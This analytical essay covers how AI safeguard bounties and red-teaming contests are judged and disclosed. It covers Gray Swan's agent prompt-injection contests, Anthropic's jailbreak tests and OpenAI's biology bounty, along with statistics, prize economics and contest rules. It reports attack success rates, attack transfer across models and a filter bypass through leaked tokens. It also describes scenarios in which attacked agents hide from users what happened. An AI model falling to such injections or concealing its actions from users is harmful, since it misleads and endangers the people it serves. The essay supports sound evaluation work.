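Gray Swan is a company that runs contests as an intermediary between developers and entrants. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people took part in the one it ran with UK AISI in the spring of 2025. They attacked agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, without knowing which company's model they faced. About 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Every model failed repeatedly, across all the kinds of forbidden behaviour entrants tried to cause.

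The prizes went to the entrants with the most breaks, the fastest breaks and the first breaks. An advantage of awarding a fixed pool by leaderboard is that sponsors save nothing by rejecting an entry, because the money goes to another entrant. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps $50,000 if it rejects a universal jailbreak.

Entrants could appeal the software's verdicts to government experts, but this corrected only wrongful rejections, because entrants had no reason to appeal when the software accepted a failed attack. Gray Swan later checked the winning attacks with a stricter AI judge before turning some of them into a benchmark, which suggests that it didn't fully trust the original verdicts.

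Dziemian and colleagues analysed a late-2025 competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as calling the wrong tool. An AI model then rated the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid what had happened, and each rating had to exceed 7. Gray Swan based that threshold on earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. The program check applied in 39 of the 41 scenarios, so most verdicts depended at least partly on the agent's observable actions.

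With so many entries, even a small error rate in judging can produce many false successes. If the judges had wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 59,000 failed submissions, about 600 of the recorded successes, or 7%, would have been false. Only about 60 of the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, were recorded as successes. If entrants submitted a quarter of those attempts for judging, as they did overall, the same error rate would account for about 30 of the 60.

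That is only an illustration, and the real error rate could be much lower. When Gray Swan reran a sample of winning attacks, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Many of the original wins could still have been flukes, caused by either the judge or the model. The stronger a safeguard is, the larger the share of its recorded failures that may be judging errors. But a strong safeguard has few recorded failures, so people could check all 60 in a few days.

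### A judge with customers

Gray Swan also tests models for the developers, so it depends on their repeat business. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also says that Reflection AI is co-sponsoring the $300,000 contest that began in October, in which its own model, Beam, is a target.

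The developers have contributed work as well as money. In the late 2025 competition, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper about it. Someone who helps write a test could prepare a model for it. There is no sign that anyone did, but it would have been easy to keep the people who designed the scenarios separate from the people who trained the models, and to say so.

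Two things suggest the sponsors don't control the results. Gray Swan reported that every model in the spring contest failed, including those of the companies that paid for the prizes. The sponsors also compete with one another, so if Gray Swan favoured one, the others would object. This rivalry protects against a biased ranking, but not against biases that would suit every sponsor, such as scenarios that avoid a weakness all their models share.

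Anthropic's models did best in both contests, and Anthropic helped pay for the first and design the second. I see no reason in the published methods to doubt the ranking, but few people can check it.

Each developer received the attacks on its own models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full data, but staff from both co-wrote the paper. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, a model anyone can download, and the software for the scenarios.

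Gray Swan can't realistically give up its customers, but it could pay someone who has no contract with any sponsor to regrade a random sample of verdicts, and publish the error rate whatever it is. Regrading 200 verdicts at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours.

### Reviewing what nobody can publish

Some secrecy is unavoidable. An answer that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous no matter who publishes it. The prompt that produced it may keep working until the company finds a fix, and it may also work on other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models in the competition. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

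Anthropic's public test shows that a company can disclose a lot about such a test without publishing dangerous answers. Although the questions were about chemical weapons, Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number who passed, the prizes, the winners' names and the grader's errors.

OpenAI's agreements are much broader. Under the 2025 terms and those OpenAI set for GPT-5.5, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". "Communications" presumably includes rejection messages, so an entrant who thinks OpenAI has misapplied its rules can't show the ruling to anyone, and other entrants can't find out whether they were treated the same way. In Taelin's challenge, by contrast, choltha and ismellpillows could argue about the rules in public. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, with vetted entrants who sign similar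 agreements, and Kahn reports that some of these contests use models without their safeguards.

A reviewer from outside the company, with permission to handle the dangerous material, could certify the result without publishing it. The procedure might go like this:

1. Before the bounty opens, the company gives the reviewer the questions, the grading standard and the version numbers of the model and its filters. It publishes a hash of the whole file.
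2. Entrants send each entry to the company and the reviewer at the same time, so the company can't lose one.
3. The reviewer runs the prompt from a clean chat on the registered version, as many times as the rules require, and grades the answers.
4. The reviewer signs a certificate that gives the result but leaves out the prompt, the questions and the answers.
5. The escrow holder pays on that certificate, and the company publishes it.

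The certificate can be short:

> Entry 31 wins. It was a single prompt, which I ran ten times on the registered version, each in a clean chat. It got full answers to all five questions in six runs, and the pass rule requires at least five such runs. The questions and the grading standard match the hash that the company published on 1 March.

Finding the reviewer is harder than writing the certificate. The reviewer has to know enough biology or chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer, have legal permission to keep it, and not depend on the company for work. A government institute comes closest, and UK AISI has already heard appeals in Gray Swan's contest. But these institutes often rely on companies for early access to models, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with those companies. A reviewer who wanted to use a grader like Anthropic's would also need answers from a model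 without safeguards, and only the developer can supply that model.

A similar review took place in June 2026, though not as part of a bounty. The White House had produced a report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model. Willison (2026) records that Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and asked for her appraisal. She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic picked her after the dispute had begun. In a bounty, the organizers should name the reviewer in the rules, before anyone knows which side the review will help.

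The non-disclosure agreement needs exceptions. Entrants should be free to say that they took part, how many questions they got the model to answer, and whether the company accepted their entry. They should also be able to show everything to the reviewer and an arbitrator, and to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

### Testing without an invitation

A researcher can avoid a bounty's secrecy agreement by testing the company's claim independently. But trying to jailbreak a model usually violates the company's terms of use, so the researcher risks losing their account or being sued. A company can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems within stated rules.

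In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) urged developers to adopt protections for researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws. The article summarises a longer, 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators among the main obstacles to reducing AI's risks.

Most companies that sell AI products offer no such protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 of them and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, which works out at about one in five of all the companies.

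Even a company with a safe harbour may not accept reports of jailbreaks. Only three of the 11 policies that took a position on such reports accepted them. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. That makes sense for a programme that pays for repairable bugs, but a researcher who has disproved a company's public claim about its safeguards may then have nowhere to send the evidence except the press.

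A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so it can't stop a prosecutor. Some material is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's intentions. The paper *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and lists guidance on such cases as one of five recurring problems. The others include people not knowing where to report a flaw and recipients not sharing reports with others who need them.

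The reporting system built in response is also called FLARE-AI. Myers described an earlier plan for a website with a standard form and a centre to coordinate disclosure. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a version in July 2026, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

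If a system like this grows, it could help people whose reports a company ignores, because other organisations would have received the same report. It would be of little use to entrants in OpenAI's biology bounties, because their agreements, as worded, seem to prevent them from reporting a jailbreak to anyone but OpenAI, even if it also works on a competitor's model.

The programmes built since 2023 differ from the search for dangerous capabilities whose cost Rethink Priorities estimated that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan mostly start with a list of questions or actions they already consider dangerous, and pay people to get past the safeguards. This makes entries easier to judge, but it can't reveal a danger nobody thought to list. Gray Swan's private contests with unguarded models may be closer to the search Rethink Priorities had in mind. They also address its worry about careless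 amateurs, since entrants are vetted and work in simulated environments. However, because of the contests' secrecy agreements, the public doesn't learn what entrants find.

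## Setting the prize and reading the result

OpenAI doubled the prize in its biology bounty to $50,000 in July 2026. Whether a bigger prize attracts better attackers depends on what else they could do with their time. An unclaimed prize is informative only if those attackers took part.

### What an entrant can expect to earn

An entrant can expect to profit if the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it exceeds the value of her time, her expenses and any legal risk. Suppose a programmer considering the bug-fixing prize values her time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 200 hours building a harness and $3,000 on computing. Entering would cost her $23,000, so she needs a better than 46% chance of winning a $50,000 prize. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the sceptic will refuse to pay, she needs a 66% chance of winning. That doubt reduces the value of the prize to her from $50,000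 to $35,000, so escrow and a neutral panel can attract entrants as effectively as a larger prize.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier did a similar calculation in 1998 about the prizes companies offered for breaking their security products. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply to his essay, quotes it. At $125 an hour for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, which he thought was too short "to even dig through the code". At the same rate, OpenAI's $50,000 would pay for ten weeks if the analyst were certain to win, but for only one week if the chance of winning were 10%.

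Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in its public test, or roughly $15 an hour across all participants. They had reason to expect less, because Anthropic had promised only $30,000 (about $8 an hour) and had offered no money for the first two days. Almost all of the 339 participants earned nothing. Most presumably took part out of curiosity, for practice or to build a reputation.

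The earlier private trial paid better, although nobody won it outright. Anthropic scaled the awards to the number of questions an attack got answered and paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. Its central estimate of the effort was 4,720 hours, which works out at about $20 an hour. (The "more than 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is near the bottom of its estimated range, 3,242 to 7,417.)

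People may also be able to sell a finding elsewhere. Exploit brokers, who buy security flaws to resell them, tend to offer far more than companies do, but only for a few kinds of flaw. The possibility of a sale gives people more reason to search for flaws and less reason to report them to the company.

### Three ways to pay

A prize for the first winner suits a claim that one success would settle, and it caps the challenger's costs. But it gives entrants a reason to hide their progress from one another, and it discourages anyone who thinks a stronger team is ahead. *Crowdsearch* (2023), an economic model of people searching for a flaw, finds that giving the whole prize to one winner attracts the most participants but isn't the best choice for the organiser after accounting for the payout. Other economists, using a different model with a fixed total prize, found that several equal prizes attract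 the most entrants. So a challenger can't decide how to divide the money from theory alone.

Paying for every valid finding keeps people working after the first success. The best evidence on how they respond to such payments comes from Google, which pays this way for bugs found in its software. In July 2024 it raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

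| | Before, per month | After, per month | Rise in number | Rise in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% |
| Bugs with exceptional reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 211% | 157% |

The elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to money, is the percentage rise in the number of bugs divided by the percentage rise in payment. It was 0.2 for all bugs and 1.3 for the exceptional ones. The number of newcomers each month did not rise, but a few of them were very productive, and experienced researchers found more of the valuable bugs.

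These results come from Google's own researchers. There were only about 28 exceptional reports in the six months after the change, and the 95% interval for their elasticity runs from 0.4 to 5.4. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, though two Google programmes that hadn't raised their published rewards saw no significant increase. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who stumbles on a bug will report it for a modest sum. A larger reward matters more to professionals, who choose where to spend the next month and whose work a safeguards bounty mostly needs.

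Paying for each finding also attracts weak reports, which somebody has to read. Wang and colleagues note that AI-written "slop" flooded some bug bounties in 2025. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's revised security bounty pays a higher multiple for good reports, such as those that reliably demonstrate the flaw. OpenAI also applied its higher rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. That is a good precedent, because researchers who expect a rise would otherwise have a reason to withhold their findings until then.

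Partial awards encourage entrants to report near misses that an all-or-nothing prize might never reveal. Entrants in Anthropic's private trial sent in 113 reports, nine of which described attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. But if partial awards are too generous, entrants will collect them and stop. In later rounds, Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions and raised those for universal jailbreaks, to a maximum of $35,000.

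A challenger could also pay for partial results on condition that entrants publish them. Boudreau and Lakhani (2014) tested early sharing in an experiment with 733 people working on a problem in computational biology. Some groups could see one another's solutions as they worked, while others kept theirs secret until the end. With early sharing, fewer people took part, and they put in less effort and tried a narrower range of ideas, but their solutions were better on average because they built on the most successful approaches. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, points out that payouts were lower in the sharing condition, so the lower payouts, rather than the sharing, may have reduced effort.

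Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research on innovation policy, concludes that early sharing is probably more useful when people already know an approach that works, and that secrecy until the end may be better when they don't. If the best system fixes 12 bugs and a challenger wants one that fixes 15, the challenger could therefore pay entrants to publish their progress. Secrecy during the contest makes sense for a safeguards bounty, because publishing a working attack is dangerous and the company wants attackers to try many different things.

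### How much an unclaimed prize supports

Schneier (1998) argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product does not show that the product is secure, despite what companies that offer such prizes like to claim. It can, however, put an upper bound on how easily people like the entrants find a break.

If entrants find breaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance is 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T. After 3,000 hours without a break, the limit is one break per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, entrants would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. The table applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's later tests, using the corresponding limits for tests in which breaks were found.

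| Test | Hours | Successes | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial, universal jailbreaks | 3,000 | 0 | None | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public test, all full passes | 3,700 | 4 | One per 925 hours | One per 400 hours |
| Public test, universal jailbreaks | 3,700 | 1 | One per 3,700 hours | One per 780 hours |
| Successor filters, universal jailbreaks | 1,736 | 0 | None | One per 580 hours |

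The public test's result is consistent with the private trial's. One pass per 925 hours is slightly above the private trial's limit, but that limit isn't a sharp boundary, and four passes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the underlying rate was the same in both tests, the chance that all four passes would fall in the public test is (3,700/6,700)^4, or about 9%. The private trial also counted only universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic judged that the public test had produced just one. The chance that a single success would fall in the public test is 55%.

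The two tests had different filters, questions and entrants anyway. The private trial's filters were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic also picked the entrants for that trial, while anyone could enter the public test. It is also doubtful that the rate was constant, since all four full passes came in the last two days of the public test, presumably because the entrants had learned from their failures.

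The successor filters are probably the best of the three, but their limit on universal jailbreaks is the weakest because they had the shortest test. Near misses help compare the filters. Anthropic counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed enough answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in 198,000 against the successor. If the successor were no better, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the improvement is likely but not certain, especially since Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between the tests.

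### Updating on silence

How far an unclaimed prize should change a reader's mind depends on how likely a valid claim was if the safeguard was breakable. Suppose there are bounties on 100 safeguards, 50 of which are breakable. If a bounty on a breakable safeguard produces a valid claim 60% of the time, 30 of the 50 will be broken and 20 will survive. The 50 sound safeguards will also survive, so 20 of the 70 unclaimed prizes, or 29%, will be for breakable safeguards. If the bounty produces a valid claim 90% of the time, only 5 breakable safeguards will survive, and the share drops to 5 out of 55, or 9%.

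The difference between 29% and 9% comes entirely from how likely the bounty is to produce a valid claim if a break exists. Able attackers have to enter, find the break in the time they have, then submit it and have it accepted. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 90% and 83%, the chance of a valid claim is about 60%. Raising that to 90% would take almost 97% at every step. Recruitment, access to the model and trust in payment therefore affect the evidence as much as the number of hours does.

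The choice of judge also affects how much outsiders can learn when no win is announced. Suppose a bounty would produce a valid submission 90% of the time, but outsiders think there is an even chance that the company would reject it or keep it quiet. They would then expect to see an acknowledged win only 45% of the time, and seeing none would lower the 50% estimate only to 35%. An honest company that judges its own bounty in secret has the same problem, because outsiders can't tell that it is honest.

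A starting estimate of 50% is also low. Entrants in Gray Swan's contests broke every model they attacked, so 95% is more realistic. With that estimate, if a bounty that would catch an existing flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, there is still a 66% chance that the safeguard is breakable. It is therefore more useful to ask how much effort a break takes than whether one exists. A company needs about 2,300 hours of testing for a 90% chance of finding a break that turns up on average once per 1,000 hours.

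### Why nobody may have claimed it

A sound safeguard is one explanation for an unclaimed prize. There are at least four others.

- **Strong attackers stayed out.** Bounty entrants found no universal jailbreak in one version of Anthropic's filters, a two-stage system, in 569,000 queries. Anthropic says in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.
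- **Somebody found a break and kept it.** In another mailing-list reply to Schneier (1998), a subscriber argued that a successful attacker would often do better to wait until the product was on sale and then use the break.
- **The rules excluded the real weakness.** One report in Anthropic's private trial seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that a software error had let entrants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer, and it didn't count the result. That is fair if the claim is about the filter, but a criminal wouldn't care which part had failed.
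- **Entrants distrusted the judge.** Someone who expects the company to find fault with a winning entry may not spend a month producing one.

Strong attackers are also getting scarcer, as Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. That figure counts everyone who joined a chat server, so it would be misleading for a company to announce that "15,000 people couldn't break our model." Gray Swan now offers training for beginners and invites its best performers to do other testing work, which may be worth more to them than a small chance of a prize.

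*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 bug bounties, found that researchers do better by spreading their effort across several programmes, and that they leave old programmes for new ones. A lack of reports in the twelfth month of a standing bounty like OpenAI's is therefore weaker evidence than a lack of reports in the first month, unless the company can show that people are still trying.

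Opening a bounty to everyone brings in more varied attacks, but limiting it to invited testers makes the risks easier to manage. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as suggesting a mixture: anyone can take part, and trusted testers get extra access. Parsons works for a company that sells both kinds of bounty programme, but the suggestion is sensible. With a mixed bounty, the challenger can report the two groups' hours separately.

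A challenger can also measure how good the entrants are by planting a flaw of moderate difficulty. If entrants miss it, their failure to find a real flaw is little evidence that none exists. That evidence is stronger if they find the planted flaw, though a real one might be harder to find. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose planting bugs for a different reason. In their model, people search harder when they know there is something to find, and one planted bug is enough to get this benefit. The company should plant the flaw only in a test copy, pay for it like any other, and give the independent reviewer a description of it in advance.

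### What a claimed prize shows

A valid win proves that one entrant succeeded once, against a particular version, under the stated conditions. It doesn't show how often the method works, and with many entrants the winner may have been lucky. It is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. The public test produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, but that total includes the hours of everyone who failed. In a later bounty on filters of the same design, Anthropic received four universal jailbreaks whose finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. A criminal might need a week with the right skills and might never succeed without them.

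The size of the prize is no better as a guide to what a break costs, because the challenger chose it. Offering $20,000, for example, doesn't show that finding a break costs that much.

The adjudicator can easily learn more about the winning method by running it 100 times, trying it on new questions, and asking the winners for a log of their hours. The adjudicator should do this after awarding the prize, so that a poor result can't become an excuse not to pay.

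### Announcing the result

The challenger should write both announcements before the test and leave blanks for the numbers. Each needs an expiry date, because people invent new attacks and companies change their models. A capability prize needs one even more, since the next model may succeed where every entrant failed. The examples below are for a $50,000 bounty on a filter, with an outside reviewer. If nobody wins, the company could publish this:

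> From 1 March to 30 April 2027, 140 people tried to find one prompt that would get version 3.2 of our system to answer all five test questions. Nobody succeeded, and the best of 61 entries got answers to three. We estimate from usage logs that participants spent 2,400 hours, including 900 hours by the 12 specialists who accepted our invitation. Another 28 specialists declined. Entrants took 310 hours to find the flaw we had planted. An outside reviewer judged every entry, and an escrow holder kept the full prize throughout. If breaks turn up at a steady rate, we are 95% confident that people like these would find at most one per 800 hours. We did not test image uploads, fully automated attacks or faults in our mobile app. The result does not show that the system is unbreakable. It expires on 31 October 2027, or earlier if we change the model or the filter.

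If somebody wins, the announcement needs the same facts about the test, plus what the reviewer learned about the winning method:

> On 14 April 2027, Entry 31 won the $50,000 prize with one prompt that got version 3.2 of our system to answer all five test questions. The winners reported 35 hours of work, and all 140 entrants together had spent about 1,700 hours by then. The outside reviewer then ran the prompt 100 times and got all five answers in 57 runs. The prompt also worked on 9 of 20 new questions on the same subject. We have not measured how long another attacker would take to find it, or whether the answers would help someone build a weapon. We did not test image uploads, fully automated attacks or faults in our mobile app. We changed the filter on 20 April, and the reviewer confirmed that this prompt no longer works. The result applies to version 3.2 before this change. We have not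 yet tested the new filter against other attacks.

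## Checking the rules for decisions the challenger keeps

A company that truthfully announces "140 people tried and nobody succeeded" can still mislead readers if it turned away the 20 applicants most likely to succeed. Outsiders can seldom find out whether a challenger did this, but they can usually tell from the published rules whether it could have. Entrants can check this too before spending 200 hours on the challenge.

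### Ten decisions

Even careful rules leave some decisions for later. Those they leave to the challenger after the challenge has opened are its residual discretion. To find them, a reader can go through ten decisions that somebody has to make in almost every challenge:

1. Who may enter. A challenger can turn away strong entrants.
2. Which protocol to accept. It can refuse every reasonable test procedure, or never reply to a proposal.
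3. Which questions to use. It can pick the ones that current systems get wrong.
4. Who runs the test. Whoever does can interrupt a run or supply the wrong version of a model.
5. Who scores the entries.
6. Who rules on exceptions, such as a server failure or a faulty question.
7. Who may change the rules.
8. Who may cancel the challenge.
9. Who releases the money.
10. Who may publish what happened. A challenger that controls this can hide a win, or a refusal to hold a test.

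For each decision, the reader notes who makes it, when, and who can review it. Searching the rules, the application form and any secrecy agreement for "sole discretion", "final", "may" and "reserves the right" finds most of the relevant sentences within minutes. Saving a dated copy also helps, since challengers edit their web pages.

If the rules don't mention a decision, such as cancelling the challenge, they don't forbid it either. The reader should write "not stated" and ask who would make the decision in practice, which is usually whoever controls the money, the servers or the website.

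Timing matters because entrants can respond to a decision made before they sign up. People who think a pass mark of 90 is too high can stay away if the challenger sets it from the start. But a challenger that raises the mark from 70 to 90 after a system has scored 75 has decided the result by turning a pass into a fail.

The value of a right of review depends on the reviewer's independence and powers, so the reader should check who appointed the reviewer, what the reviewer can overturn and what an appeal costs. The reader also needs to read the ten answers together, because one clause can cancel the protection that several others seem to give.

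### One clause that overrides the rest

The AI company Turing ran a contest with a clause like this, *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge*. Entrants had until 24 April 2026 to design and run their own evaluation of how well an AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, does a data scientist's work, using tasks they chose themselves. A panel of experts would judge the entries on creativity, rigour and organisation, without a fixed scoring scheme, and the top three would win prizes. Turing promised to notify the winners by 15 May and generally to pay them within 90 days of the announcement.

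But the company kept "final and sole discretion on what is considered a successful submission". It could also modify, suspend or cancel the programme at any time without notice, so the panel, dates and prizes could all change.

An entrant who objected would have had to sue in Santa Clara County, California, after agreeing to waive all claims and to limit Turing's liability to $100. A court might not enforce all of these terms, but few people would hire a lawyer to challenge them over $10,000, the value of 100 hours of work at $100 an hour.

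Every entrant, winning or not, also gave Turing a permanent licence to use and publish the entry and share it with clients. The terms would have let the company cancel the contest after the deadline and keep all the entries. Nothing suggests that Turing planned this. A contest with three prizes also gives a company little reason to reject any one entry, since the money would normally go to the next best. Still, the contest didn't need such a broad power to cancel. Turing could have limited cancellation to cases of fraud or a legal order, and promised to judge every entry it had already received.

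### Five sets of rules

The table applies the check to five challenges. It draws on the 2011 application form of the James Randi Educational Foundation, the contest rules attached to Lindell Management's *Petition for Order Vacating Arbitration Award* (2023), the methods Abouzaid and colleagues published for First Proof, Turing's terms, and the July 2026 terms of OpenAI's biology bounty. First Proof offered no prize, but designing it required nearly all the same decisions.

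| Decision | Randi's challenge | Lindell contest | First Proof, second batch | OpenAI's biology bounty | Turing's contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Foundation, before the test | Company, by invitation | Organisers, before the test | OpenAI, at any time | Open to people who meet published criteria; Turing checks before paying |
| Protocol | Both sides, before the test; foundation may reopen it until the formal test | Company, before the event | Organisers, before the test | OpenAI, before the test | Entrant, within Turing's guidelines |
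| Questions | Both sides, before the test | Company, which supplies the data | Organisers, before the test | OpenAI, before the test | Entrant |
| Running the test | Not stated | Entrant, at the event | Organisers | Entrant; repeat runs not stated | Entrant |
| Scoring | Not stated | Three judges the company picks | Referees advise, editors decide | Not stated for a full win; OpenAI for partial wins | Expert panel, but Turing has the final word |
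| Exceptions | Both sides, in advance; foundation may waive preliminary steps | Company, at any time | Not stated | Not stated | Turing, at any time |
| Rule changes | Both sides for the protocol; foundation for the offer | Company, if the contest can't run as planned | Not stated | OpenAI may change the scope and tell entrants | Turing, at any time |
| Cancellation | Not stated | Company, if the contest can't run as planned | Not stated | Not stated | Turing, at any time |
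| Payment | An independent person hands over $10,000; foundation pays the rest within ten days | Not stated | No prize | Not stated | Turing, usually within 90 days |
| Publication | Foundation may use all test material; entrant's rights not stated | Not stated | Organisers, on a fixed date | OpenAI, through a secrecy agreement | Turing may publish any entry; entrant's rights not stated |
| Outside review | Only a claim for payment after passing the formal test | Arbitration, for people who entered | Not stated | Not stated | California courts, with a $100 limit |

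Turing's terms are the most comprehensive but also give the challenger the most power, so detailed rules don't necessarily protect entrants. OpenAI's terms have the most gaps. They describe a win but don't specify who decides whether one has occurred, and they don't mention an appeal. OpenAI can change its terms, and in July it did so in entrants' favour by doubling the reward and keeping GPT-5.5 in scope until the date it had first announced. The terms didn't require it to do either.

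Randi's rules don't name a judge, because he wanted results that needed no judging. If the two sides disagree about a result, though, the foundation holds the prize money and the entrant has waived almost every legal claim.

The Lindell rules allowed entrants to take a dispute to outside arbitration, and Zeidman paid $7,700 when he demanded it. The company's judges had very little time, because entries closed at 6 pm on the last day and the rules required the judges to name any winners by 8 pm. Entrants gained the right to arbitration by signing a form at the front desk, so an expert whom the company had never invited did not have it.

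First Proof's organisers had no published rule for exceptions when three of the four systems had technical trouble. They gave ChatGPT a retry but left ProofCouncil's missing answer blank. The team behind Momus, the Princeton harness, reported that a timing fault had corrupted at least four calls to its model, but the organisers sent all ten of Momus's solutions to the referees unchanged. The difference in treatment was not necessarily unfair, since the causes differed and Momus's own code may have been at fault.

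The same test shows why a reader should check who appoints the judges. The mathematicians who wrote First Proof's problems also suggested the referees. One referee complained that a solution to Schwartz's geometry problem cited other papers but not "mine", which suggests that Schwartz was judging answers to his own question. He was well qualified, but an author who hoped AI would fail to solve his problem would be a poor judge for a prize.

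### Declining the test instead of rejecting the win

Rules agreed in advance can make it hard for a challenger to deny that somebody won. They may also give the challenger a reason to be more careful about whom it tests and on what terms. If so, it still has discretion, but exercises it when admitting entrants or negotiating the protocol instead of when scoring.

By choosing which teams to admit, a challenger can greatly reduce the chance that anyone wins without changing any scores. Suppose 40 teams apply for a prize. Four are strong, with a 40% chance each of passing, and the other 36 have a 1% chance each. If the challenger admits them all, the chance that somebody wins is 1 − (0.99^36 × 0.6^4), or about 91%. If it turns away the four strong teams, the chance falls to about 30%, and it can still truthfully report that an independent adjudicator scored all 36 entries.

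First Proof is the best example of the shift, because its organisers changed their rules between rounds. The first batch was open to anyone and had no formal grading. For the second, the organisers introduced blind refereeing and strict entry conditions. First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) warned that logistics would limit the number of outside systems. Abouzaid and colleagues list five conditions, but add that the final choice of four systems also depended on "discussions with interested parties". They don't report how many teams applied.

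The organisers had good reasons to be selective. Every additional system would have produced ten more proofs, each needing two or three expert referees. They also turned down offers to test companies' internal models, under their rule that models must be public, according to the Harvard staff writer Eric Moskowitz. But the Cambridge mathematician Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see those models tested, to find out where the frontier was. The scores can't show that, however fairly the referees marked the proofs.

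First Proof's organisers also kept control of the questions. In April they had the authors try the candidate problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They dropped one problem because a model's answer immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI search found a paper that made it easy. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems, so the main test used only problems that other models had just failed to solve. This was reasonable for a test of original mathematics, and the organisers disclosed it. But a sceptic who bet that AI couldn't solve "typical" research problems would gain an unfair advantage by choosing questions the same way.

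Randi's challenge left the foundation even more discretion. Once a protocol was in place, the foundation had little room to dispute a count of correct answers. But it decided which applications to accept, and its rules set no deadline for replying to an applicant or agreeing on a protocol. It promised a brief written reason for rejecting a complete application, except when the applicant's only supporting evidence was a video. It could choose among those video-only applications "by any method". Rejected applicants, like people who failed a test, had to wait 12 months before reapplying and could apply only twice.

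Under the April 2026 terms for its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI might still admit applicants it had left out of the first group, without their having to reapply. An application could therefore stay pending until the bounty ended, without OpenAI ever sending a refusal that the applicant could challenge.

Discretion doesn't have to move to admission, though. Taelin let anyone enter his A::B challenge and counted the correct answers with a program. Software scores the ARC Prize competition, which attracted more than 1,400 teams a year. Both could leave entry open because another entrant added little burden and put nobody in danger. Discretion is more likely to move to admission when each test needs expert judges, a negotiated protocol or dangerous material. A challenger can also control both admission and judging, as the Lindell company did by picking the guests and the judges.

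### Limits on refusing entrants

Challengers need some control over admission. Randi's foundation wouldn't test claims likely to cause injury, such as the ability to live without food or water. A bounty on biological safeguards can't let every applicant try to extract instructions for a weapon. Frivolous entries are also a problem when each one costs $3,000 to judge. The foundation tried to screen them out by asking for a letter from a doctor or researcher, press coverage, or a video.

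A short, closed list of reasons for refusal would deal with most of these cases. Applicants should be able to check each reason, as they can with "scored below 60 on the public practice test" but not with "not a serious applicant", which could mean almost anything. A refundable deposit also discourages frivolous entries without requiring anyone to judge character, though the challenger should waive it for people who can't afford it.

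The challenger should have to answer each application by a deadline, say 14 days. If the challenger misses it, the application can count as accepted in a harmless challenge, but in a dangerous one it should go to an outside admissions officer, who can also overrule a refusal. This officer needs the same independence as the adjudicator, including a fee that doesn't depend on how many people they admit. The same deadline and appeal should apply to protocols, with a published default protocol for entrants who can't agree on one with the challenger.

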